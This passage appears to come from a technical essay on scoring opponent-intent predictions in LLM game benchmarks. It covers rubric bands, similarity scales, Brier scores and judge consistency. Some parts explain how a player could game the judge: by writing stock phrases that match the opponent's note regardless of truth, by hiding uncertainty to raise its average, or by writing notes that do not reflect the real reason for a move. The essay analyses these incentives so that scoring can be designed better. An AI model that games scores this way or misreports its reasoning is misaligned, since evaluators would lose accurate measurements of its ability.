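A false note can also make a correct guess look wrong. Suppose O takes the bottom left corner only because X threatens to complete the diagonal, but O writes "take a corner to control the board", a stock phrase that fits many opening moves. X correctly guesses "O is blocking my diagonal", but the judge gives the guess 0.2 because the two phrases have little in common. If this score were used in training, it would count against a correct guess.

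Stock phrases could also raise scores. Both players in Strat-Reasoner start from the same base model, so they probably explain their moves in similar ways. A player may be able to match the opponent's note just by writing what it would have written after the same move. This may be a legitimate method, since people also understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position. But it predicts what the opponent will write, and it works equally well when the stock explanation is false.

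False notes do less harm when researchers compare two players on the same set of notes, because both players are scored against the same wrong answers. The comparison could still be unfair if one player comes from the same model family as the writer of the notes and finds the writer's stock phrases easier to guess.

Researchers could measure how often notes are false. One of Guan and colleagues' three kinds of test for written reasoning is the intervention, which changes something that may influence a model's behaviour to see whether the reasoning reflects the change. Kuhn poker would suit such a test because it has only three cards. A researcher could deal the player each card many times and compare its bets with its notes. If it bet equally often with all three cards but wrote "bluff" with the jack and "value bet" with the king, its notes would depend on the card even though its betting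 did not.

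## What the four bands capture and miss

Even when an opponent's note is true and specific, the judge still has to turn the match between two phrases into a number. In Strat-Reasoner, its main guidance is a list of four bands, which He and colleagues define as follows:

| Score | What belongs in the band |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | A guess that is "completely inconsistent with reality", because it goes in the "wrong direction" or is "unrelated" |
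| 0.3–0.6 | A partly correct guess, which "captures some aspects but misses key points" |
| 0.6–0.8 | A "mostly accurate" guess, which gets the "main intent" right and differs only in minor ways |
| 0.8–1.0 | A guess that is "highly consistent" with reality or matches it exactly |

When the judge compares intents, "reality" can only mean the opponent's note.

### Credit for paraphrase and partial understanding

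The four bands keep a lot of information that a simpler right-or-wrong mark would lose. Suppose O writes "block the diagonal and threaten the left column" and X guesses "block the diagonal". X has understood half of the plan, and the bands allow a score in the middle. With a right-or-wrong mark, the guess would get the same score as either a complete success or nonsense.

The top band also accepts predictions that are "highly consistent" with the note, so a player doesn't need to match the opponent's exact words. The bottom band covers guesses in the wrong direction, so "build a diagonal" should get a very low score if the note was "block a diagonal".

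Evidence from other judging tasks supports describing what each score means. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used GPT-4o and a large Llama model as judges, concluded that a judge's prompt needs both a reference answer and score descriptions for the judge to agree well with people. The Strat-Reasoner judge gets both. But longer descriptions may not make a judge more discerning. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found in an experiment on dialogue ratings that detailed instructions made scores much steadier when the prompt changed, but hardly improved the judge's ability to tell better items from worse ones.

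### A bluff with the jack

In a hand of Kuhn poker, a player bets and writes "bluff with the jack". Here are three guesses that its opponent might make, with the bands that the rubric's wording permits:

| Guess | Permitted bands | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "betting a king for value" | 0.0–0.3, arguably 0.3–0.6 | The card and the purpose are wrong, but the action is right |
| "betting to win the pot" | 0.3–0.6 or 0.6–0.8, arguably 0.8–1.0 | The guess is true but doesn't mention a bluff |
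| "bluffing with a weak card" | 0.6–0.8 or 0.8–1.0 | The purpose is right, but the guess doesn't name the jack |

The guess about the king belongs in the bottom band, because a value bet and a bluff have opposite purposes. A lenient judge could still say the guess "captures some aspects", since the player did bet. The guess should earn no credit for that, because the opponent saw the bet before guessing, but the judge's instructions don't exclude facts that both players already knew.

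"Betting to win the pot" is harder to place because the rubric doesn't define "key points" or "main intent", which makes several scores defensible. If the key point is whether the bet was a bluff, the guess misses it and belongs between 0.3 and 0.6. If the main intent was to win the pot and the bluff was only the method, the guess belongs between 0.6 and 0.8. A very literal judge could choose the top band, because nothing in the guess conflicts with the note. A judge that gives 0.8 instead of 0.3 raises the CoT score for the turn by 0.17.

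The third guess is clearly good, but whether it is exact depends on the guesser's own card, which the judge can't see. If the guesser holds the queen, "a weak card" can only mean the jack. If the guesser holds the king, it could mean the jack or the queen.

Because the permitted bands overlap, a judge could follow the rubric and still rank the guesses in the wrong order. It could give 0.75 to "betting to win the pot" and 0.65 to "bluffing with a weak card", although only the second guess would help a player decide whether to call.

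A rubric written for Kuhn poker could prevent this by stating that the key point is whether the player wants a call or a fold. The example intents in the Kuhn poker prompt come close to stating this, and a capable judge may infer from them that the distinction matters most. But the bands don't mention this distinction, because the same bands are used for all three games.

General rubrics for comparing sentences don't solve this problem either. *MindCopilot* (2026), which evaluates how people and language models write together, includes a judge prompt that scores similarity of meaning from 0 to 10. Paraphrases get 9 or 10, and pairs where one sentence follows from the other usually get 7 to 9. Anyone who bluffs is trying to win the pot, so "betting to win the pot" follows from the note and would usually get at least 7. The judge must also deduct points if one sentence is more specific and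 the extra details are critical to the claim. This helps with vague guesses, but the judge still has to decide which details are critical.

### "Wrong direction" and "unrelated" in one band

The bottom band combines guesses that misread the bet with guesses unrelated to the hand, and the two can have very different consequences. Suppose the guesser holds the queen and the other player is bluffing with the jack. If the guesser believes the other player is betting a king for value, it will fold and give up a pot of three chips that it would have won by calling. If its guess is unrelated to the hand, such as "trying to finish the game quickly", it has learned nothing about the bet but can still use its usual strategy.

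One could also argue that the guess about the king deserves the higher score, because the player recognised that the bet is either a bluff or a value bet and then picked the wrong one. The rubric doesn't settle this, so one judge may give the guess 0.0 for being the opposite of the truth, and another may give it 0.25 for addressing the right question.

A broad bottom band has some merit, because people also find low scores hard to tell apart. In *SemEval-2014 Task 3*, Jurgens, Pilehvar and Navigli (2014) wanted annotators to rate how much of a longer text's meaning a shorter one captures. They first considered a six-point scale but switched to five points because annotators had trouble choosing between the lower options. However, those options described how distantly two texts were related. It is usually easier to decide whether a guess is opposite to the truth or merely irrelevant, and a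 judge could report this as a separate label without changing the score.

### Six levels for sentence similarity

Researchers asked people to score how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning long before language models became judges. The best-known scale comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test their language systems on the same data. In *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) introduced a scale from 0 to 5 and described each level separately so that people without training in linguistics could use it. The instructions for a later SemEval round, *Semantic Textual Similarity for English*, give an example pair for each level.

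*Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) converts these levels to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing them by five, which makes them easy to compare with the Strat-Reasoner bands:

| Level | From 0 to 1 | Meaning of the level | Strat-Reasoner at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | The sentences mean the same | Highly consistent or exact |
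| 4 | 0.8 | Only unimportant details differ | Boundary of the top two bands |
| 3 | 0.6 | Important information differs or is missing | Boundary of the middle two bands |
| 2 | 0.4 | Not equivalent, but some details are shared | Partly correct |
| 1 | 0.2 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | Inconsistent |
| 0 | 0.0 | On different topics | Inconsistent |

The intent scale and the sentence similarity scale are similar at the top. At 0.6, a sentence pair has an important difference, while an intent prediction may have only minor ones. The similarity scale also divides the bottom band into two levels, by topic rather than direction.

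The similarity scale is less suitable than the bands for scoring opposites, because direction is often what matters most in a game. The example for level 2 pairs "They flew out of the nest in groups" with "They flew into the nest together." The birds fly in opposite directions, but the pair still gets the equivalent of 0.4 because the sentences share other details. By the same standard, "block the diagonal" and "build a diagonal" might also get 0.4, whereas the Strat-Reasoner rubric would put a guess in the wrong direction below 0.3.

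The similarity scale is also symmetric, so the order of the two sentences doesn't matter. Agirre and colleagues contrast this with entailment, which can hold in only one direction, as a car is a vehicle but a vehicle is not necessarily a car. Intent scoring needs some of this asymmetry, because a guess that is vaguer than the note usually shows less understanding than one that is more specific and correct. The bands don't account for this, although the judge's prompt distinguishes the prediction from the stated intent.

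The main advantage of the similarity scale is its examples. The judge's prompt in Strat-Reasoner has no scored pairs, only a placeholder that shows where to put the number. *The Serbian Semantic Textual Similarity News Corpus* gave its annotators three examples per level instead of SemEval's one, which improved their understanding of the task and the quality of their ratings. This result comes from human annotators, but a few scored pairs from each game would be easy to add to the judge's prompt. "Betting to win the pot" would be a good example to include, because it would show the judge how to score vague guesses without a definition of "key points".

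Detailed descriptions don't guarantee consistent ratings. Agirre and colleagues left open whether their descriptions made people more consistent than a plain scale from 0 to 5. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) note in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* that some Spanish data merged levels 3 and 4, which removed the distinction between important and unimportant details. The same distinction separates the two middle bands in Strat-Reasoner.

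### From a description to a decimal

The similarity scale assigns each description a single number, while a band assigns it a range. This difference creates several problems that would remain even if every judge understood the descriptions the same way.

The scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 each belong to two bands, so a guess scored 0.6 may have either missed key points or captured the main intent. This doesn't affect the CoT score, which uses only the number, but a researcher who wants to report how many predictions were "mostly accurate" has to decide how to count every 0.6. Starting each band just above the end of the one below would easily fix this.

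The lower two bands are also wider (0.3) than the upper two (0.2). If a judge always gave the midpoint of a band, its scores would be 0.15, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9. A player would then gain 0.30 by improving from an inconsistent guess to a partly correct one, but only 0.20 by improving from a mostly accurate guess to a highly consistent one. This could be justified if getting the direction right matters more than getting the details right, but He and colleagues don't explain the widths.

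The bands don't specify which number to choose within them, so judges who agree on the band may still differ on the number. Scores of 0.61 and 0.79 have the same description, though they are almost as far apart as the midpoints of two neighbouring bands. When He and colleagues had six models score the guess "Prevent opponent's diagonal" against the note about blocking the diagonal at (0,2), all six chose the top band, but their scores ranged from 0.85 to 1.00.

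Jurgens and colleagues let annotators rate in steps of 0.25, and defined a value between two levels as a blend of both descriptions. A rating of 2.5, for example, was for a pair halfway between "somewhat related but not similar" and "somewhat similar". An intent score of 0.7 has no comparable definition, and it doesn't mean that the guess has a 70% chance of being right.

Finally, the bands form an ordinal scale, which ranks guesses but doesn't show how much better one is than another. Averaging the scores treats the distances between bands as known, so the numbers assigned to the bands can determine which predictor gets the higher average.

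Suppose one player makes an inconsistent guess and a highly consistent one, and another makes a partly correct guess and a mostly accurate one. The table compares their averages under three ways of assigning numbers to the same four descriptions:

| Numbers for the four bands, from lowest to highest | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.45, 0.7, 0.9 (the middles of the bands) | 0.525 | 0.575 |
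| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 (equal steps) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 (mainly rewarding near-exact guesses) | 0.5 | 0.35 |

With the same judgments, the second player does better under the first set of numbers, equally well under the second and worse under the third. The CoT score has this problem because it averages three matches.

Averaging ordinal scores is common, and often reasonable when many small differences cancel out. Cer and colleagues also call the similarity scale ordinal, but they average five people's ratings to get each pair's reference score. Researchers who compare players by their average intent score should still check that the ranking stays the same when they assign different numbers to the bands, or report how many guesses fell into each band.

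### When the match depends on the board

Some pairs of phrases have no correct score until the judge knows the position. Suppose O writes "take (0,2)" and X guesses "block the diagonal". O is to move in both of these games, and (0,2) is the top right corner:

```
 Game 1        Game 2

 .  O  .       X  O  .
 .  X  .       .  X  .
 X  .  .       .  .  .
```

In game 1, X threatens to complete the diagonal at (0,2), so taking that corner and blocking the diagonal are the same plan. In game 2, X threatens to complete the other diagonal at the bottom right corner. If O takes (0,2), that threat stays open and the guess is wrong.

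The judge would receive the same two phrases in both games. If the correct scores are 0.9 for game 1 and 0.1 for game 2, a judge that gives the same score in both will have errors that add up to at least 0.8. A score of 0.5, for example, is off by 0.4 in each game.

The diagonal example from He and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the note gives both the square and the purpose. If the players' instructions required both in every note, the judge would need the board less often. Another solution is to give the judge the board, which takes only nine characters in tic-tac-toe. This would weaken the argument that the judge can work without a long game context, but the context in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker is short anyway. A Hanabi position takes longer to describe, and the judge would also need to know which player can see which cards.

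*C-STS* (2023) addresses the same weakness in ordinary sentence similarity. Its annotators rate each pair of sentences with respect to a stated condition, such as the instrument somebody is playing or the number of people in a scene, so a pair can be equivalent in one respect and very different in another. They can also tick a box if the condition doesn't apply to one of the sentences. An intent judge could use "the effect of the move on this board" as the condition, and a similar box would let it flag notes that are too vague to compare.

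### The range of the scale

The bands are hard to apply consistently, and a different range of numbers might help. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 25 items from each of six collections: pairs of sentences to rate for similarity, potentially toxic statements, moral choices, answers to factual questions, chatbot conversations and summaries. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated all 150 items on all three scales, with fractions allowed. The students waited about a week or more before switching scales so that they were less likely to remember their earlier ratings.

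For each item, Li and colleagues compared the average human rating with the average model rating. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of averages are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group consistently gives higher scores, even if both groups rank the items identically.

| Scale | Agreement on all items | Agreement on sentence similarity |
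|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 |

Li and colleagues found that, over all items, people and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale. The average distance between their scores was also smallest there, at 11.1% of the range, against 12.2% on the 0–10 scale and 11.5% on the 0–100 scale. Agreement was also highest on the 0–5 scale when the models were compared with the six men and the six women separately.

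Sentence similarity is the closest of these tasks to intent matching, and the scale from 0 to 100 did best on it. Agreement was 0.928, compared with 0.905 on the scale from 0 to 5, and the average distance was 8.7% of the range, compared with 10.2%. But these results come from only 25 pairs, so the difference in agreement could easily be due to chance. The type of task made a much bigger difference than the scale. On the scale from 0 to 5, agreement was only 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for chatbot conversations. If intent matching resembles sentence similarity, the judge in Strat-Reasoner may also reach high agreement.

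The study's figures average six models, which removes some of each model's individual errors, so they look better than a single judge's would. Over all tasks on the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o alone reached 0.816, Qwen3-32B 0.731 and a small Mistral model 0.596. Strat-Reasoner relies on one judge, which is much smaller than Qwen3-32B. The study's sentence pairs were also easier to judge than many notes about a game, because they were full sentences that usually made sense without further context.

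One pair of sentences from the study shows that people and models can disagree about which details are important. One sentence attributes an estimate of nearly $2 billion in fire damage to Governor Gray Davis, and the other to state officials. On average, people gave the pair 2.83 out of 5, while the models gave it 4.00. People may have attached more importance to the missing name. Li and colleagues think the disagreement arose from a failure to connect the governor with the state officials, but a model that missed the connection should have given the pair a lower score than people did. Divided by five, the ratings are 0.57 and 0.80, so this one detail separates a partly correct prediction from one on the edge of the top band.

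Li and colleagues' prompt for sentence similarity gave the score range and four things to consider, but didn't describe any score. The four included grammar and shared vocabulary, which an intent judge should mostly ignore. Their prompt for chatbot conversations did have bands, such as 2.1 to 3.0 for "Average" and 3.1 to 4.0 for "Good". The study didn't compare these bands, which don't overlap, with other bands or with none, and it didn't test a scale from 0 to 1.

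Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, included a decimal scale from 0 to 1. They had ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, converted all scores to a scale from 1 to 7, and compared them with human ratings. The average error was 0.44 points for the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, and 0.55 points for the 1 to 7 and -3 to 3 scales. At least part of this gap occurred because judges overrated toxicity on the -3 to 3 scale. The results don't suggest that using decimals between 0 and 1 makes judges less accurate.

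The same experiment varied how much detail the prompt contained. The longest version described the main points on the scale and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Agreement with people on toxicity rose from 0.910 with the shortest version to 0.941 with the longest, while agreement on sentiment was already about 0.96 and barely changed. Clearer instructions seem to help more when the task is open to interpretation, as scoring vague predictions of intent is.

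A change of range can still alter individual scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales, then converted the results to a 0–100 range. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–1, the average score fell on all six main benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.4 points. Scores changed by more than 10 points for 4.8% of answers on a benchmark of difficult chat requests and for 28.1% on one that tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but they are a good reason not to compare a 0.8 from Strat-Reasoner with an 8 out of 10 from LLM-Hanabi, whose rubrics also differ.

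Kim and colleagues also found that the judge gave certain numbers disproportionately often. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. The problem became much smaller when the prompt told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%.

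They didn't test scoring with a rubric, and 1.0 is a more natural maximum than 7.2, but the top band in Strat-Reasoner would still benefit from a similar instruction. A judge may now give a perfect paraphrase anything from 0.8 to 1.0. A rule that two phrases describing the same plan get 1.0, however different their wording, would at least define the highest score.

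## Scoring against actions, labels and probabilities instead

The bands are hard to apply because the judge has to decide how close two freely worded phrases are. Researchers can avoid this decision by asking the player for an answer that a program can check. The player might name the opponent's next move, pick an intention from a fixed list, or give a probability.

### Predicting the move

Strat-Reasoner uses a language model judge to compare the predicted next move with the opponent's actual move, which the game already records. A few lines of code could replace the judge if players had to write their predictions in a fixed format, such as two coordinates in tic-tac-toe or "call" or "fold" in Kuhn poker.

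The code would give the same score every time and use very little compute. It would also avoid the doubts about stated intent, because an opponent can't misreport a bet the way it can misreport its reason for betting. A program could also compare expectations, since both are named moves, but the correct answer would still be something the opponent wrote.

A program that checks for the exact move can be too strict. If X opens a game of tic-tac-toe in the centre, the four corners are equivalent by symmetry, so a player who knows that O will take a corner has a one in four chance of naming the right one. A judge could give partial credit for the wrong corner. The program could treat equivalent squares as the same, but somebody would have to write that rule for each game.

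Accuracy also depends on how many moves are available. A player who faces a bet in Kuhn poker can only call or fold, so an opponent guessing at random will predict half of these replies correctly on average. An accuracy of 60% would be unimpressive in that case but excellent on a board with eight free squares.

The main loss is the reason for the move, since a correctly predicted bet may be either a bluff or a value bet.

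### Choosing from a list of intentions

Researchers can also put reasons into a fixed format. In *INTERINTENT*, Liu, Anand and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five-player Avalon, a hidden-role game in which three loyal players try to complete a series of quests and two evil players secretly try to make the quests fail. In each round, the players discuss who should go on the next quest and then vote.

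Before speaking, a player chose two or three intentions from a list of 31, grouped into seven categories such as defence, deception and teamwork. One intention is to support the proposed team, and another, for evil players, is to cast suspicion on innocent players. After the game, a model read a player's speech, along with the votes, earlier results and discussion, and predicted which two or three intentions the speaker had chosen.

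A program can score these guesses with the F1 score, which combines the share of guessed intentions that are right with the share of true intentions that the guesser found. If the speaker chose three intentions and the guesser picked two, one of them correctly, the shares are 1/2 and 1/3, and the F1 score is 0.4. Liu and colleagues report it out of 100:

| Who guessed | GPT-3.5's intentions | GPT-4's intentions |
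|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| People | 61.3 | 65.2 |

Random picks would average less than 10, so both models used some information from the speeches. But GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than people on GPT-3.5's intentions and 18 points lower on its own. These models date from 2023, so the gap doesn't tell us how well current models would do. The human scores came from three master's students, who answered 300 questions between them.

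Some guesses are easier to score when players choose from a list of labels than when a judge grades their answers. If a list for Kuhn poker contained "bluff" and "value bet", a player would have to choose one, and nobody would need to decide how much credit "betting to win the pot" deserves.

Entries can still overlap. The Avalon list of intentions includes both opposing a team because one of its members seems evil and raising concerns about a member who was on a failed quest. A single speech could easily fit both, but a guesser who picks the wrong one gets no credit for being close. This may be one reason people scored only 75.2 and 83.3 on an easier version of the task, which included the player's private thoughts as well as its speech.

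A list can also leave out the true reason. Liu and colleagues wrote their list from their own experience of Avalon, had GPT-3.5 extend it, and had people remove unreasonable or redundant entries. A similar list for Kuhn poker would probably not include "I always bet when I act first", so a player with that habit would have to choose a label that doesn't apply.

It is also unclear from the labels whether stated intent is the right answer. It helps that players in Avalon choose their intentions before they speak, but human annotators rated only 47.5% of GPT-3.5's responses and 64.8% of GPT-4's as good at following those intentions. A guesser could therefore correctly infer the purpose of a speech and still lose points because the speaker hadn't followed its chosen intentions.

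### The queen in Kuhn poker

A player that has to pick one label or write one sentence can't easily express how unsure it is. In Kuhn poker, being unsure is often correct. For example, when an optimal opponent bets, a player holding the queen faces the jack a quarter of the time and the king otherwise.

The best prediction is therefore "25% jack, 75% king". A common way to score it is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting and is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If q is the forecast probability of a jack, the loss is (1 − q)² when the opponent has the jack and q² when the opponent has the king. Lower is better, and the average loss over many such hands is:

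¼(1 − q)² + ¾q²

| Forecast | Loss if jack | Loss if king | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly a king (q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 25% jack, 75% king | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 50% jack, 50% king | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certainly a jack (q = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average loss. Forecasting a value bet with certainty is no better than forecasting 50/50, even though it puts all the probability on the likelier card.

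In general, if the true probability of a jack is p and the forecast is q, the average loss equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the opponent's unpredictability, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

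A judge that scores one sentence creates a different incentive. Suppose it gives 1 for the right reason and 0 for the wrong one. "Betting a king for value" will average 0.75 and "bluffing with the jack" 0.25. The honest sentence, "probably a king, but a jack one time in four", is harder to score because the bands have no rule for it. One reasonable rule would be to give as much credit as the sentence gave to the true answer, which is 0.75 for a king and 0.25 for a jack. But the honest sentence would then average only 0.625:

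¾ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.25 = 0.625

The player would do better to hide its doubt and always write "king".

No sentence can match the opponent's reason every time, so even a player who understood this opponent perfectly would average at most 0.75. In another game, a player with the same understanding might average 1.0. Hiding doubt could also affect the player's own decisions. If it became certain that every bet meant a king, it would always fold the queen, and its opponent could start bluffing with every jack.

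The program that runs a Kuhn poker game knows both cards, so it can score these forecasts without a judge or a note. The forecasts could also show whether a player has noticed that its opponent always bets first. A player that has noticed will forecast 50/50 and have an average loss of 0.25, while one that still forecasts 25/75 will average 0.3125. The difference would be clear only after many hands, since each hand gives one card to check against.

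Forecasts of this kind can only cover questions that someone thought to ask in advance and that can be answered from the game. In Kuhn poker, the hidden card is a good substitute for the reason behind a bet, but tic-tac-toe has no such card.

### Opponents with known strategies

Single outcomes are noisy, so some researchers use opponents whose true probabilities they know. Wang and Liu had language models watch rock-paper-scissors games. Each player followed one of 19 strategies, such as always playing paper, playing rock half the time, or copying the other player's last move. Each model received the list of strategies and up to 50 recent rounds, and named the strategy it thought each player was using. The two named strategies imply how often the first player should win, draw and lose, and Wang and Liu compared this forecast with the true distribution.

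They used three measures. Cross-entropy penalises a forecast that gives little probability to common outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, and the last measure compares the average payoffs. They also counted how often the observer named both strategies correctly over 200 rounds:

| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
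| Two players with different random mixtures | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One player reacts to the other's last move | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

Observers sometimes made good forecasts without understanding the players. In the second match, GPT-4o-mini had a low Brier score throughout, although it never named both strategies. One reason is that different pairs of strategies can produce similar results. A player that chooses its moves uniformly at random wins, draws and loses each a third of the time against any opponent, so an observer that recognises this player can make a perfect forecast without knowing anything about the other one.

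The observer also had to name a single strategy for each player, so it couldn't split its forecast between two likely candidates. It reported a confidence level, but none of the three measures uses it.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) asked models directly for probabilities. The game is repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins otherwise. The opponents are computer programs, some of which form beliefs about the other player and update them after each round. The researchers can therefore look up the exact probability of the opponent's next choice and what the opponent expects the model to do.

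Forecasts were tested on recorded games, so a model's own choices couldn't change what happened next. The main measure was the average squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. This was compared with the same measure for a constant forecast of 50%, a useful baseline because it requires no understanding.

GPT-5.4 failed this check when it had to infer the opponent's expectations from the history alone. Its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%. These correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 11 percentage points. The task resembles the comparison of expectations in Strat-Reasoner, except that the right answer is a number inside a program rather than another model's note.

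The experiments also show why winning is weak evidence of good forecasts. Xie, Zhao and Wilson trained two versions of a small Qwen model on examples of good choices, and both earned more points as seeker and as hider against an opponent that models how others learn. The researchers also tested one version's forecasts on six recorded games. Its average squared error had fallen from 0.168 to 0.131, but the constant forecast had an error of only 0.052. In a game with two choices, a seeker will make the same move whether it gives the hider a 51% or a 99% chance of being in the first location, so it can play well with very inaccurate probabilities.

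Training directly on the true probabilities worked much better, but only when the prompt described the type of opponent and its settings. With this description, the small model's error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In a later test, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving it out of half the training examples reduced the error on prompts without it by about a third, but forecasts for the simplest learning opponent got worse.

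Brier scores from different papers aren't always comparable. Xie, Zhao and Wilson count the squared error for one of the two choices, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 against actual moves. Wang and Liu add the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 2. They treat 1 as the maximum and average the score with the other measures without rescaling it, which can give it more weight than they intended.

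The obvious drawback of using opponents with known strategies is that they are simple programs. A language model's true move probabilities aren't known in advance, but researchers could estimate them by running it many times from the same position and counting its moves. This would be practical for an evaluation but would take a lot of compute during training. It would also still measure only what the opponent does.

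### Do better judged scores go with better play?

If judged scores measure something useful, models with higher scores should also play better. The LLM-Hanabi results fit this, as game scores correlated at 0.76 with first-order scores and at 0.58 with second-order scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret you.

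Fourteen models are too few to support that ranking. Standard 95% confidence intervals are about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and 0.07 to 0.85 for the second, so the second could easily be the higher of the two true values.

The correlations may also just reflect general ability, and the three Llama 3.1 models fit this explanation well. From the smallest model to the largest, the game score rose from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and both judged scores also rose at every step. Liang and colleagues would probably see the same pattern if they replaced the intent scores with scores on a mathematics exam.

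A higher judged score doesn't always come with a higher game score. Llama 3.3 70B had an average judged score of 75.8 but a game score of only 7.2, while QwQ-32B had a lower judged score, 72.1, and a game score of 28.3. Llama may have understood the hints but played badly, or it may have written explanations that were easy to match. The correlations can't show which happened. Comparing games played by the same model would help, because its general ability would stay the same.

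An experiment that changes only the prediction would be better still. *Epistemic Self-Play for LLM Agents*, the subtitle of *EPIAGENT* (2026), describes a small Qwen model that guesses its opponent's hidden style of play and then chooses a move based on the guess. In one test, the researchers kept the trained model the same and replaced its guesses with either a random style or the true one. The table gives its average reward in a five-round version of Kuhn poker:

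| Guess about the opponent | Playing first role | Playing second role |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True | 0.232 | 0.195 |

Better information about the opponent led to better results in both roles, and also in a bargaining game. General ability can't explain this, because the model was the same throughout. But the test used four assigned styles of play and no judge.

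The model learned to make these guesses without a judge or labels. After each guess, the training program measured how probable the next observation was if the guess was right, and gave a higher reward for a higher probability. The opponent doesn't have to write down its reasons. However, the model names one style at a time, so it still earns the most reward by always naming the most predictive style, and it doesn't learn from this reward to report "25% one style, 75% another".

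### Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction

A player can also predict its opponent correctly and then ignore the prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models are broken because they don't account for this. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond to it sensibly functional theory of mind. Researchers usually assume that people who can predict others' behaviour will use that ability when they respond.

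Riemer and colleagues' simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. They measured literal theory of mind as the percentage of moves that a model predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind, they measured regret, which is how many fewer points a player scores than it would have with the best possible strategy. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a player can win every round with paper, so choosing at random gives an average regret of 1 point per round.

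LLAMA-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.971 per round, almost the same as playing at random. If it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. A basic program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.083.

Riemer and colleagues asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, which might explain why they didn't match. But showing the model the prediction before it moved didn't fix the mismatch. With this method, Mixtral, another open model, predicted 92.0% of moves and still had a regret of 0.643. Strat-Reasoner's players also write their predictions before their final move, but that order alone doesn't guarantee that they use them.

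A model can also adapt well while predicting its opponent poorly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.074, slightly better than the basic program, but it predicted only 63.7% of its opponent's moves. Following its own predictions would have raised its regret to 0.544. A judge that scored this model's predictions would have underestimated how well it could adapt.

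In the hide-and-seek experiments, GPT-5.4 struggled more to infer what its opponent expected than to act on that information. It chose the best move in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimates of the opponent's expectations, and in 96.3% when Xie, Zhao and Wilson gave it the true ones. LLAMA-2, by contrast, could predict a very simple opponent but didn't act on the prediction.

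## Whether the same judge gives the same score twice

A judge may score the same two phrases differently the second time, unlike a program that checks moves. For example, it could score "betting to win the pot" against "bluff with the jack" at 0.7 and then at 0.5.

Neither Strat-Reasoner nor LLM-Hanabi tests whether the judge gives the same score on a repeat run. He and colleagues report only one score per model for their diagonal example, so the differences between the six models may be partly due to chance. All the evidence on repeatability in this section therefore comes from other judging tasks, such as grading essays and checking summaries.

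### Why percentage agreement misleads

The obvious way to measure repeatability is to run the judge twice and count how often it gives the same score. Suppose a judge labels 100 predictions "right" or "wrong", and the two runs compare like this:

| | Second run: right | Second run: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First run: right | 91 | 4 |
| First run: wrong | 4 | 1 |

The runs agree on 92 of the 100 predictions, which sounds excellent. But the first run marked five predictions as wrong, and the second run confirmed only one of them. A judge that ignored the predictions and wrote "right" at random 95% of the time would agree with itself almost as often:

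0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, use Krippendorff's alpha instead, because it corrects for this chance agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, averaged over pairs of scores for the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 if the runs agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8.

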